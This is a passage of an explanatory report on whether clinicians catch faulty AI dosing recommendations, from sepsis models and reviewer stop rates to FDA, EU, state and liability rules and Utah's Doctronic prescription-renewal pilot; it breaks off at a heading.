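Testing the safety of either software or doctors requires first defining which doses are unsafe. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous choices, then counted how often doctors had made them.

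| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

These definitions are rough. Doctors left more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure untreated, and the untreated patients tended to be less ill than the rest, so some of the "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate.

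Doctors made one of the four unsafe choices 21,489 times, at about 2.2% of all decision points. The AI Clinician would have made them 20,079 times. After it was retrained with a heavy penalty for each unsafe choice, it would still have made them 18,929 times, which is 12% below the doctors' figure but most of its original total. A fixed rule could flag all of these choices, because their definitions use only a few measurements and doses. Clinics would do better to check for such errors automatically, so that doctors can concentrate on errors that no simple rule describes.

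### OVISS and the trouble with unfamiliar advice

The most prominent successor to the AI Clinician addresses a narrower decision, which is when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors start treatment with norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), trained a model on 3,608 patients in California to recommend each hour whether to add it, and tested the model on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

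The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min) instead of 0.37. When doctors had acted as the model recommended, their patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

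That result may reflect better care in general, because doctors who started vasopressin at the recommended time may also have given antibiotics sooner, which the model had no data on. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance that doctors followed the model and the chance of death by a little over 45%. The link with survival was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or weighted the rewards differently.

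The model's rewards are open to question. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained one point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Over a long stay, these small gains could outweigh a death. They also note that randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs have found only weak evidence that the drugs reduce deaths (relative risk 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial (VASSPR) describes a comparison of early and late vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, which should provide better evidence on timing.

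Until such evidence arrives, a doctor asked to approve the OVISS model's advice would have difficulty deciding when to accept it. For more than half of patients, the model recommends a drug that doctors did not give. A doctor who rejects every unusual recommendation leaves treatment as it would have been without the model, and one who always defers to the model catches none of its errors. Software can improve on doctors only where it disagrees with them, but those are the cases where a doctor's judgement is least reliable for telling whether the software is right.

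### How advice moves a doctor's dose

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how far the AI Clinician's advice influences doctors. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for a series of patients on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 patients under a mixture of four conditions:

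- the patient's data alone
- the data plus the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data plus the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data plus the recommended doses and an explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to a state.

The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour and their vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 µg/kg/min, compared with the prescriptions of doctors who saw the same patient without it. With the explanation added, the shifts were 85 ml an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min, so the explanation had no further effect. Seeing other doctors' doses produced smaller shifts that were not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the advice no more closely than those who didn't.

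The experiment shows that advice changes prescriptions, but not whether it improves them, because no one knows the right dose for these patients. To test that, the same research group needed advice that was clearly wrong.

### How many unsafe doses doctors stopped

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. The researchers invented all the AI advice, making it safe for four patients and unsafe for two, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but nobody had tested it on live patients.

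For each patient, the doctor examined the evidence and prescribed a dose, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses because it also counts cases in which the doctor would have asked a senior colleague or another doctor for an opinion. Juniors asked for one in 70% of cases, and seniors in 28%. The nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to allow one of the unsafe doses, and two of the 38, both juniors, agreed.

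These conditions made wrong doses easier to catch. The errors were extreme, nobody hurried the doctors, and a third of the advice was unsafe. On a real ward, where bad advice should be much rarer and a doctor may have several other patients waiting, attention could easily slip. Festor and colleagues warn that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped.

The unsafe advice also sometimes influenced the doses doctors set themselves. Their vasopressor prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The average includes doctors who accepted the unsafe dose, but it suggests that a clinic should check what doctors prescribe after rejecting advice, as well as how often they reject it.

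Eye-tracking glasses gave some indication of how the doctors spotted the errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 doctors from this experiment whose glasses had worked properly. Their eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They looked at the four explanations on the screen an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference. They did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have caught the errors mainly by comparing the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind.

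However, the experiment was a weak test of explanations because the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. Doctors could not have found a flaw in the reasoning that appeared only when the dose was wrong.

The group has also tested the AI Clinician itself. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, it first ran in shadow mode, with off-duty doctors judging its advice, and the next study was to run it at the bedside in four UK intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists among its outcomes whether doctors would intervene if a machine were about to give the AI's dose. Those answers would show how often doctors object to the software's real advice, which the simulation could not do.

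### When the errors are less obvious

Most wrong doses are less extreme than those in the simulation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by a different sepsis model. This model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On past records it scored better than doctors overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems.

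The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases and randomised them to one of three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output.

| What the doctors saw | How often they chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
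| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups did significantly better or worse than doctors without advice. But the group given a single recommendation did much better than the recommendations themselves, so these doctors must have been correcting many of the model's mistakes.

Doctors also showed signs of automation bias. They chose the AI's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time when they saw it and 8.0% when they didn't, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Doctors shown a list of treatments to avoid chose good treatments less often when the AI had wrongly listed them. Partial acceptance protected the group shown a single recommendation from poor advice. Many of these doctors chose a treatment one step away from it, for instance by keeping the fluid plan and changing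 the vasopressor, and these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further from the advice. An approval screen should therefore let doctors edit a dose, because a choice between "accept" and "reject" would have ruled out many of their best decisions.

Doctors in other fields have caught far fewer errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Training doctors in how AI works may not be enough to prevent this. Sivaraman and colleagues point to "often sub-optimal use of AI" by clinicians, citing, among other evidence, a 2026 randomised trial of automation bias in which doctors with AI-literacy training used a language model to help make diagnoses.

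### What the rates mean for 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software recommends 1,000 doses and 20 of them are harmful. Reviewers who stop 60% of the harmful doses would let 8 through.

Reviewers also reject good advice. If they turn down 5% of the 980 good recommendations, they reject 49. With the 12 bad recommendations they caught, that makes 61 rejections, of which about one in five was correct. The table compares this with the rates from the simulated ward and with safer software.

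| Harmful doses per 1,000 | Share of harmful doses stopped | Share of good advice rejected | Harmful doses that get through | Good recommendations rejected | Good ones rejected per harmful dose stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 8 | 49 | 4 |
| 20 | 83% | 29% | 3 | 284 | 17 |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 1 | 50 | 42 |

Rejecting good advice does little harm if the doctor's own dose is about as good, as it often is in sepsis. It does more harm if the software is better than the doctor, or if the patient goes without treatment while someone reconsiders. In the second row, review does more good than harm if a harmful dose is more than about four times as bad as losing a good recommendation. That condition is easily met when the harmful dose is a fatal overdose and losing the recommendation means a slightly worse dose. In the last row, a harmful dose has to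 be more than 42 times as bad, so review becomes harder to justify as the software improves, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

### The time it takes to check everything

Doctors in the 2023 computer experiment took about 80 seconds per patient. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study the median was 106 seconds, and in the simulated ward, where doctors also examined the patient, the average was 5.4 minutes. A 20-bed unit whose software recommends new doses every four hours would produce 120 recommendations a day. Checking them all would take nearly three hours at 80 seconds each, or almost eleven hours at 5.4 minutes each.

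More accurate software won't necessarily save doctors time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports that a language model had drafted on how well patients were keeping to their treatment. The physicians changed only 8.3% of the content on average and found one minor safety concern. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no difference from writing the report by hand. Because they remained responsible for each report, they checked all of it, which the researchers call an "accountability paradox". The pilot was very small and involved no doses, and the time savings were the physicians' own estimates. But the same logic applies to doses, because a doctor who signs for one must either do most of the work of choosing it or trust the software.

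Intensive care already has a way to avoid this problem. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the bedside nurse adjust the drugs within a reasonable range. Software working within preset limits would take over part of the nurse's task, and the doctor would review the target and the range instead of every dose.

### Designs that could improve review

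One option is to ask for the doctor's own dose before showing the AI's. The doctors in the simulated ward had done this when they reached 83%, and the eye-tracking results fit the idea that having a dose in mind helped them. But every doctor in the experiment worked this way, so we can't tell how many errors they would have caught otherwise. There is some support from outside medicine. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, reduced overreliance. Recording the doctor's dose first also lets software compare the two doses and send only large disagreements to a second doctor. This would have been useful in the simulation, where doctors asked for another opinion on about half of the unsafe doses they had failed to stop.

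Sivaraman and colleagues found that a single clear recommendation worked better than a list of treatments to avoid. They had expected that offering several options, or warning doctors off the worst ones, would help keep doctors thinking. Some doctors complained about being shown conflicting options with similar confidence.

Showing doctors how uncertain the software is could direct their attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, if the software's confidence tracks its accuracy. GPT-5-chat's confidence did not track its accuracy in its potassium answers. Using past records, Sivaraman and colleagues found that their model did worse when the plausible treatments differed widely from one another. They suggest flagging such cases on the screen, but have not yet tested whether doctors make better decisions when they see the flag.

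Explanations might help more if doctors could check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, reports that such explanations encouraged people to examine the evidence in the image. A dose is harder to check because nothing in a patient's chart shows directly that 0.2 µg/kg/min is right and 0.4 is wrong.

A clinic could test its own reviewers by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong in the normal queue and counting how many the doctors stop. The simulated ward was in effect such a test, but a hospital can't learn from it how its own staff perform at the end of a night shift. To estimate a stop rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, a clinic would need about 92 planted errors. At an error rate of 2%, collecting as many genuine errors would take about 4,600 recommendations, and the clinic might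 never learn about the ones its doctors missed. Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and the clinic must make sure that none can reach a patient, even after a doctor has approved it.

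## What US and EU rules require of the person who approves

US and EU rules both give the reviewer a formal role, so how well reviewers catch wrong doses also matters legally. In the US, whether a clinician can check a recommendation helps determine if the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. In the EU, manufacturers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, and hospitals must assign that oversight to people able to do it.

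### When the FDA leaves software alone

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
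3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding on treatment.

Requiring a clinician's approval is not enough to qualify software for the exemption. Advisor Pro sends its advice to a clinician before any patient sees it, but it would fail the first criterion, however carefully the clinician checked the advice, because it analyses weeks of pump and glucose-sensor records.

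The first criterion depends partly on how often a device takes measurements. The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The ramipril patient's blood pressure readings, two a day for a week, fall between the two. They would probably meet the criterion, because the FDA gives an example of heart failure software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure, and it does not cite the first criterion as a reason for calling that software a device.

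The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining whom the software is for, what data it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. The ramipril patient's doctor might see the guideline, the week's readings and a warning that the patient's last potassium test was eight months ago. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

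The fourth criterion's weakness is that it requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for the software's advice, and they may not do so. When Nagendran and colleagues added explanations to the AI Clinician's advice, doctors changed their prescriptions no more than they did with the advice alone. A product could meet all four criteria even if most of its users never opened the explanation. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

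The FDA justifies its caution partly by automation bias, which it expects to grow when a decision is urgent. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency cites only one article for this, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. Sivaraman and colleagues' newer experiment supports the general concern, but it compared kinds of advice, not amounts of time to decide, so it does not show that urgency makes the bias worse.

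### What the January 2026 guidance changed

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation counted as a device. Under the January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software still fails the third criterion, so its developer depends on a policy that the FDA could change without a new law.

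Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Cooley calls the new policy on single recommendations a significant departure, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance within the same overall approach. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA took no public comments beforehand, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

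The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct how it treats urgent decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for industry, the agency's Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras explained that the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. Software for urgent decisions therefore remains a device, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as one.

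The new policy is hard to apply to dose changes because there is often more than one reasonable dose. The ramipril patient's doctor could choose 7.5 mg, 10 mg or a second drug, so software that recommends only 10 mg may not qualify for enforcement discretion. A developer would be safer offering a list of options. But a list may not help doctors decide. In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors did no better with several options than with no advice.

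### Three versions of the same product

The table applies the criteria to three products that a clinic might use for the ramipril patient.

| What the software does | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists two doses and a second drug, with the guideline, her readings and the evidence behind each option | Not a device | Her doctor can check the basis and has days to do it |
| Shows "10 mg" and an "accept" button | Device | The doctor cannot see the basis |
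| Raises the dose to 10 mg itself | Device | It replaces the doctor's judgement |

One of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments for a doctor who has plenty of time to decide, resembles the second product. The software is a device because it neither provides the full studies behind the ranking nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. A language model can write persuasive reasons for almost any dose, but that would not be enough to keep the software from being a device, since the FDA also expects a description of the data and the validation.

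A small difference in what software does can determine whether it counts as a device. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can qualify for the exemption, but software that estimates the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can also be exempt, but the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device because its sepsis advice is more urgent.

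Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption, because the third criterion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. The FDA's example is a mealtime insulin calculator for people with diabetes.

### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

Because no one approves each dose, the FDA focuses on what happens when the system fails. Its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that adjust treatment based on a patient's measurements. It recommends that manufacturers examine faults in every part of the loop, including the sensor, the controlling software and the pump. It also recommends that they define a fallback mode, a safe way for the device to operate when its measurements are no longer reliable. For example, Control-IQ returns to the programmed basal rate when sensor readings stop.

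The guidance also covers the people who supervise the device. Someone who rarely has to act may lose track of what the machine is doing, or lose the skill to take over, so it recommends that manufacturers test whether users can understand the alarms and step in. The FDA also has binding rules for the software in automated insulin pumps. Manufacturers must provide data on clinical performance, secure the connections to the pump and sensor, and ensure that treatment stays safe if a connection drops.

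### The consultation on generative AI

Most of these rules predate language models that can hold a conversation, plan several steps and change an order. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It contains 26 questions, on topics including risk assessment, testing a model's competence before sale, monitoring it afterwards and regulating agents (AI that carries out tasks by itself). The FDA invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026).

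According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs a user towards an action, or takes the action itself, and how much harm a wrong output could do. These scales would suit dose changes better than simply classifying software as a device or not. A program that lists options for ramipril would rank low on both, and one that changes a norepinephrine drip by itself would rank high on both. However, two products with the same "accept" button could pose very different risks if doctors checked one product's recommendations carefully and accepted the other's without checking. A developer could test for this by planting errors in the recommendations and measuring how many the doctors stop.

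The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US organisation of doctors, has used the term "augmented intelligence" since 2018 because it wants AI to support doctors' judgement rather than replace it. Covington reports, however, that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Supporters of autonomous AI care have also turned to the states, which license doctors.

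### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it counts as AI and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. A program that only applies a dosing table written by doctors may not count as AI under the Act, though device law still covers it.

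Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
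- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Nothing in this list requires a doctor to approve each dose. An automated insulin pump could comply if its user understands the alarms and can stop it. The duty on automation bias is also modest, since a manufacturer might try to meet it with a warning and a training module. Training alone may not prevent the bias, so a hospital should also test its reviewers for it.

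Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use the systems. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Authority and support matter for dosing because a junior doctor who cannot reach a senior colleague at night, or a nurse whose manager complains about every override, may have the training to reject a dose but little power to do so.

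These duties do not yet apply to most medical software. The EU's amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
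| AI in products under EU safety laws, which include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties may change again before they apply to dosing software. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) discusses a mechanism in the amendments for relief in particular sectors. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

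### When an approved decision is still automated

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Because dosing software uses health data, the exceptions narrow to explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

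A change in a blood pressure drug or in insulin could well be significant enough to fall under Article 22. If software makes the change alone, the clinic needs one of its exceptions. If a doctor decides, Article 22 does not apply, but EU data protection authorities have said that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court similarly ruled, in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

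By the same reasoning, a dose that a doctor approves in two seconds may still be an automated decision. Acceptance rates cannot establish whether it is, because the Chinese hospital doctors who adopted nearly all of the software's insulin recommendations may have examined every one and found them sound. A clinic would have better evidence of human review if it could show that its doctors had the patient's data, spent enough time on each case and sometimes changed the dose.

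### Who may prescribe

US federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe them, and the states decide who gets a licence. State laws are generally written on the assumption that the practitioner is human, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Utah has temporarily made an exception for some prescription renewals. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature says otherwise.

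Preset limits largely remove the need for software to have its own prescribing authority. When a doctor orders insulin with a starting dose, a rule for changing it and a maximum, the doctor is generally the prescriber, and the software carries out the order. The software needs its own authority if it goes beyond what a clinician has ordered, for instance by adding a second drug.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* would let AI qualify as a practitioner under federal law. The AI would need authorisation from the state involved and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation, so the bill would not by itself let any software prescribe. A member of the House of Representatives introduced it in January 2025, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

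State legislators have proposed both removing and requiring human control over AI prescribing. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have licensed AI to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), they followed a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, and would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, licences that varied with the AI's autonomy and a two-year provisional stage under state supervision. Both legislatures ended their 2026 sessions without passing them. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2993* would punish doctors who let AI prescribe without keeping "full control and responsibility for the prescription". It went to a Senate committee in February 2026.

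California has gone furthest towards requiring a human decision. Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which analysed the July version, the bill also bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licence. A Californian clinic could therefore use software that proposes raising a patient's ramipril dose to 10 mg, but it would probably break the law if it let the software prescribe the increase on its own.

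A companion law, Senate Bill 503, should give approvers better information. It requires developers to tell clinics what kinds of data they trained a system on, how they tested it, and what its limitations are. Reed Smith expects clinics to welcome this because developers have generally been unwilling to share these details.

A Texas rule for behaviour analysts, who treat patients but do not prescribe drugs, is more specific about what approval involves. Manatt Health reports that they must personally review AI-assisted treatment material, verify that it is accurate and evidence-based, and document the check in the client's file. Under a similar rule for doses, a clinician could not approve a change just by clicking, but each approval would take longer.

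### Who is liable for an approved dose that was wrong

Suppose the ramipril patient's doctor approves 10 mg although a recent test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she ends up in hospital. In the US, she could sue the doctor for malpractice. She would have to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused her injury. The software's recommendation would not by itself excuse the doctor. A bad outcome would not prove negligence if a careful doctor could have approved the same dose on the same information.

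She might also sue the clinic, for instance for giving its doctors too many recommendations to check. Or she might sue the developer for a defective product or careless design. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer might also argue that the doctor's failure to override the recommendation was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal link between the developer's mistake and the injury.

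That defence may well fail, because courts usually reserve it for events that nobody could reasonably foresee. A developer can easily foresee that some doctors will miss errors, since doctors in the simulated intensive care ward missed even some extreme ones. But the injured patient or the doctor may first have to contest the defence in court.

According to CalMatters' *AB 2575*, California law already bars those who develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred them from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI relieved them of liability. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, protected workers from retaliation whether they overrode the technology or complied with it. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979, which gives Californian clinicians a right to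 use their own judgement from January. But in *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac observes that the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law.

Other states have left AI liability to the courts. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on the subject in 2026, and none had passed when it published its mid-year review. A Missouri bill would have shifted liability towards clinicians by extending malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI.

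EU law is about to become clearer than US law on this point. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer of a defective dosing program would therefore still be liable if a doctor failed to catch the program's error, although the manufacturer might try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

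Critics of approval steps worry that companies want a clinician's signature mainly so that someone else takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The worry has some basis. If software recommends 1,000 doses, 20 of them harmful, and doctors stop 60% of the harmful ones, eight harmful doses will reach patients, each with a doctor's approval on file. The doctors did not build the software and may have had 80 seconds for each case.

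There are good reasons to keep some responsibility with the doctor, who may be the only one who knows that the patient feels dizzy when she stands up. The risk of a lawsuit also encourages doctors to check carefully. But they can face a claim if they reject sound advice from the AI and the patient is harmed, so liability does not always make them more cautious. Developers can correct an error for every patient at once, which no individual approver can do. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it.

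Each party should be responsible for the harm it could have prevented. A doctor should answer for ignoring a clear kidney warning, a clinic for a queue that nobody could check properly, and a developer for software that left out the kidney result. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the doctor saw, how long they had and whether they had first chosen a dose of their own. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for this purpose because patients often bring claims years after the injury.

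## Utah's prescription renewals: removing doctor approval in stages

State laws generally allow only licensed clinicians to prescribe, but Utah can suspend such a rule for one company at a time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can do this for up to a year, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In return, the company must report its results. The office has used this power to let software renew prescriptions. At first a doctor approves every renewal. If all goes well, doctors eventually check only a small sample of renewals after they are issued.

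Doctronic was the first company to get an agreement. It offers a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Both sides signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025. The service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026.

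### What the software may do

Doctronic's software may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose. The agreement covers about 190 drugs and excludes injections and controlled substances, such as opioids.

Ramipril is on the list, so the 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure could use the service if she lived in Utah. The software could renew her 5 mg tablets, but only a clinician could raise the dose to 10 mg. A renewal would work as follows:

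1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and the dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it tells her that it cannot help.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
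4. The software takes a medical history and applies clinical guidelines to her answers.
5. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The medical history has eight parts:

- the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
- the condition it treats
- how well it is working
- side effects
- interactions with her other medicines and supplements
- recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the right laboratory tests
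- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

The pharmacy check would help if her doctor had raised the dose to 10 mg in spring and she photographed an old 5 mg bottle. But if the doctor had told her by phone to take two of her 5 mg tablets, the pharmacy would have no new prescription on record, and the software would depend on her answer about how much she takes.

Renewing the same dose can also be a mistake. If her blood pressure averages 152, renewing the 5 mg dose leaves her undertreated for another 90 days. Patients tell the software whether the drug is working, but high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so a patient who doesn't measure it at home may answer that she feels fine.

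Before the software discusses a patient's request, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing. Under the agreement, patients also consent to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from AI and can send any that worry them to a Doctronic doctor.

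### The three phases

The agreement removes the approval step in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Review every decision before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Review every decision after it has taken effect |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample of decisions, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase.

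The state has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, the software could have qualified to renew blood thinners by handling 250 prescriptions that were mostly for allergy tablets. The state also took butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine, off the list.

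The agreement sets no pass mark. Doctronic must report measures including how often doctors agree with its software, and the office judges whether the results are good enough. Seven months into the programme, Doctronic was still in phase one, so doctors were approving every renewal in advance. The twelve-month agreement ended in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office.

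### The first five months of results

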